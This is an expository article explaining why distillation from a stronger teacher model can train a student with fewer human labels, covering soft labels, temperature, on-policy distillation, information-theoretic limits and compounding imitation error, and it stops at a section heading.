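# Why a stronger teacher's outputs can train a model with less data than human examples

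## What is being compared, and what counts as a sample?

In knowledge distillation, one machine-learning model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, and named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a small, fast model that could serve many users as accurately as a large, slow one. Developers of language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, now use distillation well beyond that purpose. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learns from more than ten specialised teachers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in which a large model teaches small ones using roughly a tenth of the processor time that reinforcement learning (training by trial and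 reward) would take.

In direct imitation, the simpler alternative to distillation, people write or choose the answers and the model learns to copy them. Distillation often needs fewer examples or fewer hours of human work to reach the same performance. This is surprising at first, since most teachers learned from human writing too. The difference matters for supervision as well as budgets, because people can check only a small part of what a capable model produces. The number of human judgements that a training method needs therefore affects how closely people can supervise such models.

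### Learning from people and learning from a teacher

Suppose a developer wants a small language model to answer school science questions. Each question is a prompt. In direct imitation, the developer hires people to write answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. In distillation, the developer sends the same kind of question to a teacher, such as a much larger model, and trains the small model, called the student, on the teacher's outputs.

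If the prompt is "Which planet has the hottest surface?", a person might write "Venus", which is a hard label, meaning a single chosen answer. A teacher model can also supply a hard label by writing out its answer, or it can supply a soft label, which is a probability for every possible answer, perhaps 90% for Venus and 10% for Mercury. For a paragraph-long answer, the soft label is a set of probabilities for the next token at each position.

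To learn from soft labels, a training program needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the KL divergence. For each possible answer it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages those logarithms, using one of the two distributions for the weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

If the student gives Venus and Mercury 50% each, the divergence weighted by the teacher's probabilities is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Weighted by the student's probabilities, it is about 0.74 bits. The order of the distributions therefore matters, although both versions are zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the teacher-weighted version ("forward" KL) emphasises answers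 to which the teacher gives high probability, while the student-weighted version ("reverse" KL) penalises the student for putting probability on answers to which the teacher gives low probability. The same formula works for a hard label, which is a distribution with all its probability on one answer. For this undecided student, the forward divergence from the label "Venus" is exactly 1 bit.

For longer questions, another choice is whose attempts the student trains on. A student asked how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Saturn may divide the distance by the speed correctly and then forget to convert seconds to minutes. One complete attempt like this is called a rollout. Training is on-policy when the student learns from its own current rollouts, and off-policy when the text comes from people, the teacher, or an earlier version of the student, whose attempts, Song and Zheng point out,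 become outdated as training proceeds. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, likens off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but whose positions a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The student therefore gets feedback on what it wrote after forgetting the conversion, a situation for which a correct answer written in advance offers no guidance.

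The overseer is the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal. In direct imitation, this is whoever writes the answers. When the teacher is a model, the overseer can be someone else. For example, a person may comment on the student's attempt, and a model may then turn the comment into probabilities for each token. The student copies the model, but the developer cares about the person's judgement.

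### Four counts behind one phrase

A method is sample-efficient if it needs few samples to reach a given performance, but "sample" can mean different things. It can mean a human judgement (an answer that a person writes, chooses or marks), a distinct prompt, or a supervised token, which is a position in a text at which the student receives a target. Writers often also count computation, although it is not a sample.

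An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose the student has 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the teacher has 30 billion, every answer is 200 tokens long, and the student reaches the same accuracy with both methods. In direct imitation, people write one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, and the student trains on each answer once. In on-policy distillation, people check 500 of the teacher's answers to make sure the teacher is suitable for the task. The student then makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, and the teacher scores every token.

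| Count | Direct imitation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 10,000 | 500 |
| Distinct prompts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Supervised tokens | 2 million | 3.2 million |
| Computation (arithmetic operations) | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row assumes that training takes about six operations per parameter per token and running a model takes about two, a rule of thumb also used in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Almost nine tenths of the computation for distillation comes from running the large teacher on the student's attempts. Distillation needs one-twentieth as many human judgements but 18 times as much computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher.

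Whether the extra computation is worth the human labor it saves depends on what each costs, and here it clearly is. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes the distillation in about nine minutes, whereas people would need some 1,670 hours to write 10,000 answers at ten minutes each. The advantage shrinks with a far larger teacher or many more attempts per prompt.

In real experiments, the amount of data saved also depends on what is counted. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics by on-policy distillation, once with 3,840 distinct prompts and once with a single prompt, using 3,840 rollouts each time. The student scored 46.77 on competition problems with the full set and 44.74 with the single prompt. The single-prompt run cut the number of prompts more than a thousandfold but did not reduce the number of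 rollouts, because the student still wrote 3,840 of them and the teacher still scored them. The choice of prompt also matters. In the same study, with a teacher trained on programming instead of mathematics, selected single prompts left the student with programming scores from 50.03 to 61.37, compared with 53.30 before distillation.

The same number of prompts can also produce very different numbers of tokens. When Wang and colleagues used 48 prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the student received 1.19 million supervised tokens, while 48 prompts from the harder DeepMath collection produced 16.63 million. Training on the GSM8K prompts for longer, until the token counts roughly matched, raised the average score only from 44.01 to 44.84, compared with 51.02 for DeepMath. So the content of the tokens makes a large difference even when their number is about the same.

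The estimated saving in computation also depends on what is counted and how it is measured. Thinking Machines estimated the computation needed to raise an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation needed a ninth as much as training on more teacher-written solutions if those solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to write them. The comparison relies on a projection, since nobody ran the larger off-policy training. Measured in processor hours, the ninefold saving becomes roughly eighteenfold, because a teacher can read a finished text in parallel but must write one token after another. *OmniOPD* (2026), which describes a related training method, assumes that each token the teacher writes is equivalent to 8.3 tokens it reads.

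### What makes a teacher stronger

A teacher needs an advantage over the student only during training, and only on the training questions. The most familiar advantage is size, as in the Qwen3 family, where a large model produces answers or probabilities that a small one is trained on.

An ensemble gets its advantage from averaging its members' predictions. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting values. One model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, the ensemble of ten classified 61.1%, and a single student distilled from the ensemble classified 60.8%. No member was larger than the student or was trained on other data.

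A model can act as its own teacher when it has extra information. The developer shows one copy of the model a worked solution, a demonstration or an error message, then trains a second copy, the student, to match the first copy's probabilities while seeing only the question. The extra information is called privileged information because the student won't have it when deployed.

A model can also become a stronger teacher by spending longer on each question. It might answer forty times and use the most common answer as the training target. It might also search, as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero does. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations to find a better move than its network's first guess, then trains the network to predict that move. The next search starts from the improved network.

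Finally, the teacher may be a person with AI assistants, called an amplified overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to several copies of the current model. The model then learns to imitate the person's answer.

### A limit that seems to rule the saving out

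The same theoretical objection applies to all these teachers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, states that a result computed only from some data cannot carry more information about the world than the data did. For example, a summary of a witness statement can be clearer than the statement, but it cannot contain evidence that the witness never gave.

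This applies to the science questions. If nothing in the teacher's training text bears, even indirectly, on the surface temperature of a newly found planet, the teacher can still write a million fluent answers about it, but a student trained on all of them has no better grounds for an opinion than the original text provided. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) writes every random choice made in training as a separate variable and shows that this randomness does not change the limit. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs, even when each round starts from the current parameters.

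Besides the data, the designers' assumptions and outside feedback can raise the ceiling on a model's information about its task. The assumptions may be built into the structure of the network, for instance, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts them among the inputs. Outside feedback can come from a proof checker, a test that runs the model's code, or fresh human data. In Li and colleagues' bound, a model's information about the task is at most what its data contain plus whatever the outside signal adds to them. They also count a fixed teacher as an outside signal. This is right from the student's side, since the teacher may have been trained on a lot of data that the student was not. But the teacher's information is limited in the same way by its own data, assumptions and feedback.

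How can a teacher trained on human data be a better source than that data? In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter teacher on 200 million tokens of web text. They then trained a new student of the same size and design on a mixture of that text and text the teacher generated. The student beat its teacher by a wide margin, matching the level they project for single models of unlimited size trained on the same 200 million tokens. They remark that this seems impossible by arguments like the data-processing inequality.

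The theorem still holds, because it limits the student to the information in the 200 million tokens, which the student also saw, and the teacher had extracted far less than that. The inequality limits what any learner could extract from data, but it doesn't determine how much a particular training run will extract or how many examples it will need. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this difference with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense, the ciphertext is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover the plain text, but a reader without that computation learns almost nothing until someone deciphers it. They define a measure of the information that a limited predictor can use, and processing the data can increase that information. Finzi and colleagues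 make a similar case from AlphaZero, which learns chess from the rules, without human games. The rules fully determine good play, but a player with limited time is far better off with the trained network than with the rulebook.

Measurements of distillation fit this reading. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training on text when both have enough data or computation. Distillation can reach the same performance faster when the budget is limited and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. They also note that researchers have not agreed on why distillation works.

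There are five possible explanations, and several may hold at once. First, the teacher may have already learned from far more text than the student's developer could buy, and the student benefits from that text without it being counted as the student's data. Second, a teacher's probabilities may contain less noise than individual human answers, which include slips and accidents of wording, so the training signal is more consistent from one example to the next. Third, the teacher may have extra information, such as a worked solution or the result of a test. Fourth, it may have used extra computation, through search, voting or long working, to reach answers that were implicit in what it had learned but that it could not give in a quick reply. Fifth, when the teacher is a person with assistants, the person's part may consist of easier subtasks, splitting a question and combining the replies,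 which a model can learn from fewer examples than the whole task would need.

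## How much more does a soft label tell the student than a single answer?

In 2015 Hinton and colleagues also used their speech-recognition model to measure how much soft labels could reduce the data needed for training. The model had 85 million parameters and sorted sounds into 14,000 categories. It reached 58.9% accuracy when trained on hard labels for about 700 million short stretches of speech, or 2,000 hours. With hard labels for only 3% of that data, about 20 million stretches, it reached 44.5%. A model of the same design reached 57.0% when trained on the same 3% with soft labels from a teacher.

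The teacher, however, had learned from all 2,000 hours of speech, which people had to record and transcribe. Only the student was trained on just 60 hours. So the experiment shows that a trained model can pass on most of what it has learned through relatively few examples, but not that a model could learn the task from 60 hours without a teacher. As in Busbridge and colleagues' measurements, the saving depends on a teacher that already exists or will have other uses.

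Of the two students trained on 3% of the data, the one with hard labels overfitted, meaning it learned quirks specific to its training examples. It classified 67.3% of those examples correctly, but its accuracy on new speech peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so the researchers had to stop training early. The student with soft labels classified slightly fewer of its training examples correctly (65.4%), but its accuracy on new speech settled at 57.0% without early stopping.

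### Temperature

A hard label that picks one of 14,000 categories can carry at most log₂(14,000), or about 13.8, bits. A soft label also contains the relative probabilities of all the wrong answers, which show how the teacher generalises. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model that sees a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one.

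A well-trained teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer. For one handwritten 2, it might give a probability of one in a million to a 3 and one in a billion to a 7, and for another 2 it might do the reverse. These differences show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but probabilities this close to zero have almost no effect on the student's training.

Hinton and colleagues' remedy is a setting called temperature. A network first computes a score z for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

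qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only possible answers, the label for the first of those 2s at a temperature of 5 would be about 93% for 2, 5.8% for 3 and 1.5% for 7. At a temperature of 20, it would be about 54%, 27% and 19%. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and is then used at a temperature of 1.

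The best temperature depends on the student's size. Students trained on handwritten digits with 300 or more units in each of two layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better. High temperatures make the student match even the scores of very unlikely answers. The teacher's training hardly constrains those scores, so they may be mostly noise, and a very small student seems to do better by ignoring them.

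Soft labels can teach a student to recognise a digit that is missing from its training examples. A small network made 146 errors on the test digits when it learned from hard labels, and 74 when it also learned from soft labels, close to the 67 of its large teacher. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors occurred because a single number, which set how readily the student answered "3" in general, was far too low. After the researchers raised that number (by an amount they chose using the test digits, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should), the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits, information that hard labels for those pictures don't contain.

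### How many examples each kind of label needs

These experiments do not separate the value of the label from the details of particular networks. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, studied how many examples any student would need, without using networks. Their teacher is a table that gives a fixed probability for each of A possible answers to each of S possible inputs. The student sees n inputs drawn at random, each with an answer the teacher draws from those probabilities, and tries to reconstruct the table.

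They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each answer, averaged over the inputs. An error of 0.05 means that, on average, 5% of the student's probability would have to move to other answers to match the teacher's. The table below gives their rates, without constants and logarithmic factors, and what these imply for 1,000 inputs, 50 answers and an error of 0.05.

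| What the student sees for each input | Error after n examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer (hard label) | √(SA/n) | 20 million |
| The sampled answer and its probability | SA/n | 1 million |
| The probability of every answer (soft label) | S/n | 20,000 |

With hard labels, the student has to estimate each answer's probability from how often that answer comes up, so halving the error takes four times as many examples, as in an opinion poll. If each label also includes the probability the teacher gave the answer it drew, the student can copy that number exactly the first time the answer appears, and the only remaining error comes from answers that have not yet appeared. A full soft label gives the probability of every possible answer, so one example of an input is enough to learn them all. The error then comes only from inputs missing from the training data and does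 not depend on the number of possible answers.

The thousandfold reduction in data in this example is the product of two factors. Using exact probabilities instead of counts reduces the data needed by a factor of one over the error, here 20, and seeing all the answers at once reduces it by a further factor of A, here 50. Soft labels therefore help most when there are many possible answers and the student must match the teacher closely. If an error of 0.2 were good enough, the reduction would be 250-fold.

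The middle case matters because companies often limit what their models return. Zhao and Zhu note that an early interface to OpenAI's GPT-3 returned the probability of each token it wrote, while the one for GPT-4 at the time returned only the text. They also found that the obvious training method, which weights the usual loss for each sampled answer by its probability, leads the student towards probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. If the teacher gives Venus 90% and Mercury 10%, the student would give Venus almost 99%, however many examples it saw. Penalising the squared difference between the logarithms of the teacher's and student's probabilities avoids this.

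The figure of 20 million comes from Zhao and Zhu's worst-case rates, so it is not a forecast for a real model. Their simulations reproduce those rates only on problems built to be that hard. For soft labels, the worst case has many rare inputs that take a long time to appear. If all 1,000 inputs were equally common, about 3,000 examples would leave only 5% unseen. For hard labels, the worst case is a teacher that spreads its probability over many answers. When the teacher is nearly certain of every answer, a sampled answer reveals almost the whole distribution, and hard labels also reach an error proportional to 1/n. Soft labels therefore add little for the final answer to a sum but more for ordinary prose, where many tokens could reasonably come next. A language model can supply a soft label for every one of those positions in the text.

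A tabular student also learns about each input separately, while a neural network generalises across similar inputs and usually begins with knowledge from earlier training. Finally, the theorem measures error against the teacher, so a student that perfectly copies the teacher's mistakes has an error of zero.

### The noise in a single answer

Developers usually care about error against the truth. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains how soft labels can reduce that too. Many inputs have no single correct label. Suppose that 70% of competent people would call the animal in a blurred photograph a wolf and 30% would call it a dog. The best possible soft label gives exactly those probabilities, and the paper calls a teacher that produces such labels a Bayes teacher.

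Let ℓ(y) be the student's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) when the label is y. The developer wants a low average loss over all photographs and all the labels that people might give them, but has only N labelled photographs from which to estimate this average. The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity into the part that comes from differences between photographs and the part that comes from differences between labels for the same photograph. For any fixed student, the variances of the two estimates are:

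Hard labels: (1/N) · [ Var over x of E(ℓ | x) + E over x of Var(ℓ | x) ]

True soft labels: (1/N) · [ Var over x of E(ℓ | x) ]

Here x is the photograph. With a true soft label, the training program averages the loss over the possible labels directly, so the second part disappears. Both estimates are right on average, and the one from soft labels is never noisier than the one from single answers.

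If the student gives wolf 80% and dog 20% for the blurred photograph, its loss is 0.32 bits when the label is "wolf" and 2.32 bits when it is "dog". The true average is 0.92 bits. A single hard label gives one of the two losses, and the average over 100 people's labels would typically still be off by about 0.09 bits, whereas one true soft label gives the true average directly. Soft labels lose this advantage if everyone agrees on the label, or if the student's loss is the same for every plausible label, as it would be for a student that gave wolf and dog 50% each.

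A soft label in effect summarizes very many hard labels for the same input. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) gives the exact relationship for linear regression. If the teacher answers each input k times and the student trains on the average, the noise in the targets and the variation between students both shrink in proportion to 1/k.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem in which they knew the true probabilities. They trained simple students on 5 to 500 examples, using either hard labels or the true probabilities. Students trained on the probabilities were clearly more accurate when examples were few, but the difference disappeared as the number of examples grew.

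A steadier estimate of the loss does not necessarily make the student more accurate, though. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) raises this objection, noting that the reduction in variance follows directly from a textbook law and does not explain the improvement in accuracy. Menon and colleagues offer a bound on the student's true loss that tightens as the variance falls, but a tighter upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) provides better support through experiments in which teachers whose probabilities were closer to the true ones produced more accurate students, with less fluctuation near the end of training.

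### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues therefore added a term for the teacher's error. Write R for the student's true average loss, R̃ for the estimate computed from the teacher's soft labels, pₜ for the teacher's probabilities and p* for the true ones. Then, for some constant C:

E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ (1/N) · Var[pₜ · ℓ] + C · (E‖pₜ − p*‖)²

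The first term is noise, which shrinks as the student gets more examples, while the second is bias, which stays the same however many examples the teacher labels. If an overconfident teacher labels the blurred photograph 90% wolf and 10% dog, the estimated loss for the student above is 0.52 bits instead of 0.92. Hard labels from people don't have this bias, so enough of them will give a more accurate estimate than the biased teacher does. For this one photograph, six would be enough. *Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of the work, states more generally that distillation should help when the teacher's error harms the student less than fitting scarce labels would.

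The most accurate teacher may therefore not be the best one. Accuracy depends only on which answer the teacher ranks first, while the bias depends on all of its probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained networks of 8 to 56 layers to sort photographs into 100 classes, and used each as the teacher of an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In an artificial problem, the researchers also distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing which answer it ranked first, and the student became less accurate even though the teacher's accuracy stayed the same.

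Raising the temperature can also make the teacher's probabilities more accurate, because large networks are often overconfident and a higher temperature flattens their probabilities. In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student did best at 3. These temperatures are close but not equal, which is reasonable because the theory gives only an upper bound on the error.

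The derivation assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples. A teacher that labels its own training examples for the student may have memorised them, which would make its probabilities too confident. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021), which also bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's, addresses this with cross-fitting: the developer splits the data into parts, and the soft labels for each part come from a teacher that did not train on it.

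### A gain without any noise

Soft labels can be useful even for questions whose answers are beyond doubt, so reduced noise is not the whole explanation. Phuong and Lampert (2019) showed this in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*. Their teacher sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each of d features by a weight, adding the results and checking whether the total is positive. Its labels are consistent, so there is no noise to remove. The student has the same form and must find the weights.

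A hard label shows only whether the total was positive. A soft label is a fixed function of the total, so the student can in effect recover the total from it. Each soft label then gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, and d examples in general position determine all of them. For pictures of 784 pixels, 784 soft labels let the student copy the teacher exactly. A finite number of hard labels generally leaves a range of weights that fit equally well.

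With fewer than d examples, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps) finds the best approximation the examples allow, provided the weights start at zero. Adding an example never makes that approximation worse, and Phuong and Lampert note that this is not true of learning from hard labels. If there is a clear gap between the two classes, the bound on the student's error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

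The result requires exact soft labels and a student that can represent the teacher perfectly, and neither condition holds when a small network learns from a large one. But it shows that soft labels also reduce the data needed because they are more precise. Soft labels of 51% and 99% correspond to the same hard label, but they indicate very different distances from the boundary between the classes.

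Precision should matter most when the student has few examples relative to what it has to determine. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which even an ideal teacher helps only if the student has more parameters than examples. With more examples than parameters, the best possible teacher is the ground truth, and distillation cannot beat direct supervision. The speech experiment fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence. Its model had 85 million parameters, compared with 20 million examples in the reduced set and 700 million in the full set.

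### Soft labels from people

This mathematics doesn't require the teacher to be a machine. Zhao and Zhu mention that their theorem would apply equally well to a person who can state probabilities. Should a developer ask people for soft labels?

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, compared the two kinds of label by counting the comparisons a learner can read off from them. A comparison has the form "this picture is closer to the typical dog than to the typical cat", and each is worth at most one bit. With n examples spread evenly over k classes, they count

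Hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

Soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

A hard label shows that a picture is closer to its own class than to any other class, and closer to that class than pictures from other classes are. A soft label also ranks the remaining classes for each picture, and ranks all the pictures by how close they are to each class. The next table shows three cases, with the share of all possible comparisons in brackets.

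| Examples and classes | From hard labels | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, 10 classes | 180 (5.3%) | 900 (26%) |
| 100 examples, 100 classes | 19,800 (0.5%) | 990,000 (25%) |
| 10,000 examples, 10 classes | 90 million (0.02%) | 500 million (0.1%) |

With one example per class, soft labels reveal about a quarter of all the comparisons regardless of the number of classes, while the share from hard labels shrinks towards zero as the number of classes grows. When examples far outnumber classes, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe the two as similar because both counts grow with the square of the number of examples, but with ten classes soft labels still reveal more than five times as many comparisons. The counts overstate the difference somewhat, since many of the comparisons follow from one another. In the researchers' simulations, a code with far fewer numbers than there were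 classes could often replace a full soft label.

In the largest test with people, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), 2,571 online workers sorted 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Each photograph received about 51 judgements, 511,400 in all, and the share of votes for each class became its soft label. Eight network designs trained on these soft labels correctly classified an average of 84.5% of other photographs from the collection, compared with 83.5% when trained on the original hard labels. On a much less familiar set, where for instance a zebra counted as a horse, the averages were 51.4% and 49.4%.

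Human soft labels improved the model's accuracy slightly and its probabilities more. Cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell by 29% on the familiar photographs and by 38% on the unfamiliar ones. But the comparison held only the number of photographs fixed, not the number of human judgements. Each soft label required judgements from fifty-one people, and the same effort could have produced hard labels for half a million different photographs. The experiment did not test that alternative.

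A later experiment shows that the soft-label format itself contributes little here. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) trained networks on the same 51 judgements per picture in two ways. One group used the averaged soft label, and the other used one person's hard label, picked from the 51 at each training step. Their losses on new pictures were 1.325 and 1.293 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A student that sees a picture many times, with a different person's answer each time, still learns the distribution. The benefit comes from having 51 opinions about one picture, whether or not they are averaged first.

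Substantially reducing the number of annotators requires each one to give more than a single answer. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people for the most probable class and its probability, optionally the second most probable, and any classes that were definitely wrong. About six such responses per picture gave a loss of 1.369, far better than the 2.026 from ordinary hard labels and close to the 1.325 from 51 votes, which took 8.5 times as many annotators. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) studies a variant that needs only one annotator, who gives an answer and a confidence score. A formula then spreads the remaining probability over the other classes.

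However, Collins and colleagues report that these responses take significantly longer to give. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a person needs about k times as long to give probabilities for k classes as to pick one. At that rate, six full soft labels over ten classes would take about as long as 60 hard labels, more than the 51 they replace. Asking only about the top two classes, as Collins and colleagues did, should take less time, which is why Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend labels that cover a few likely classes. They also found that when people rated every class on a sliding scale, the labels contained more errors, and networks trained on them did worse on familiar pictures than networks trained on simpler soft labels.

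A soft label's advantage therefore doesn't depend on whether a machine or a person wrote it, but soft labels are easier to get from a machine. A network computes a probability for every possible answer each time it runs, whether there are ten categories or 14,000, while a person needs extra time for each additional number.

### Regularisation and class similarity

Two older explanations compete with the ones above. The first is regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. On this view, a soft label helps because it is not completely certain, and its content hardly matters. Label smoothing is a direct test of this because it softens the label without adding any knowledge. It takes a small share of the probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all the classes.

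Smoothing does surprisingly well in small experiments. With 80 examples per class, Sucholutsky and colleagues measured a loss of 1.80 for hard labels, 1.71 for strongly smoothed ones and 1.67 for the best human soft labels. With 8 examples per class, the losses were 2.20, 2.13 and 2.12. Smoothing, which needs no extra labelling, achieved about 70% of the gain in the first case and nearly 90% in the second. Hinton and colleagues reported no run with smoothed labels on their 3% of the speech data, so some of their gain may also come from regularisation.

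Menon and colleagues' analysis also explains this. A smoothed label is a poor estimate of the true probabilities, but it varies less than a hard label. Using it adds some bias and reduces noise, which can be a net benefit when there are very few examples.

Smoothing cannot explain all of the benefit of soft labels, because it treats every picture of a 2 alike. A student could not use smoothed labels to learn to recognise a 3 without seeing one in training, or to recover a linear teacher's weights. In the human experiments, smoothing did not help to recover which pictures people regard as similar, but labels from real judgements did. Peterson and colleagues also gave every picture in a class the same soft label, based on how often people confused that class with others. For one network design, the loss against new human judgements was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 with these class-wide labels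 and 0.34 with a separate label for each picture. On a fresh set of photographs with ordinary labels, the figures were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.49, so separate labels added little to class-wide ones in that test.

The second explanation is that soft labels teach the student which classes resemble each other, as with the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot. The student that recognised 3s without having seen any must have relied on such similarities, so they can help. But distillation also works with only two classes, where there is just one wrong answer to give a probability to. Zhao and Zhu cite experiments of this kind as evidence against the explanation, and Phuong and Lampert proved their result for the two-class case. In Zhao and Zhu's theorem, a student trained on soft labels needs far fewer examples even though the answers are unrelated symbols.

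## What changes when the teacher grades every step of the student's own attempts?

So far, each label has applied to one self-contained question. A language model's answer is a sequence of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A student trained on fixed demonstrations learns to continue correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

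### How errors grow over a long sequence

Suppose a student chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make about εT of them in T steps. But one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, and there the student may go wrong at every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

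J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With an error rate of 0.1%, a student that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 4.9 of 100 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Over 200 steps it gets about 18.8 wrong, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

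Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the student trains on the recording. Then the student performs the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee becomes

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the error rate on situations that the students reached during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length. If no expert could repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

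DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. It needs an expert to label every situation the student gets into. Hiring a person to do this is expensive, but a teacher model can do it cheaply.

For a long time the squared term was the usual explanation of why copying fails on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it disappears under conditions that are fairly common in practice. The student must train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and use the same parameters at every step. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and its behaviour must be among those the student can represent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

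J(expert) − J(student) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is a reward instead of a cost, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses from. The formula depends on length only through R. If every step can earn one point, R equals the length and the loss grows linearly with length.

The student and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps that chance below a constant divided by n, however long the run is. Ross and Bagnell's bound instead holds the error per step fixed, so a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can affect.

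But language models usually pick their tokens at random from a distribution, and for random experts the guarantee is weaker. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length, and Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this, even one that questions the expert about the student's own attempts. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the student, such questioning does not improve on copying when the student can represent the expert exactly. A small student usually cannot represent a large teacher exactly, so questioning may still help in cases their theorems do not cover. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks, and the results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. The evidence for grading a language model's own attempts therefore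 has to come mainly from experiments with language models.

### One attempt, token by token

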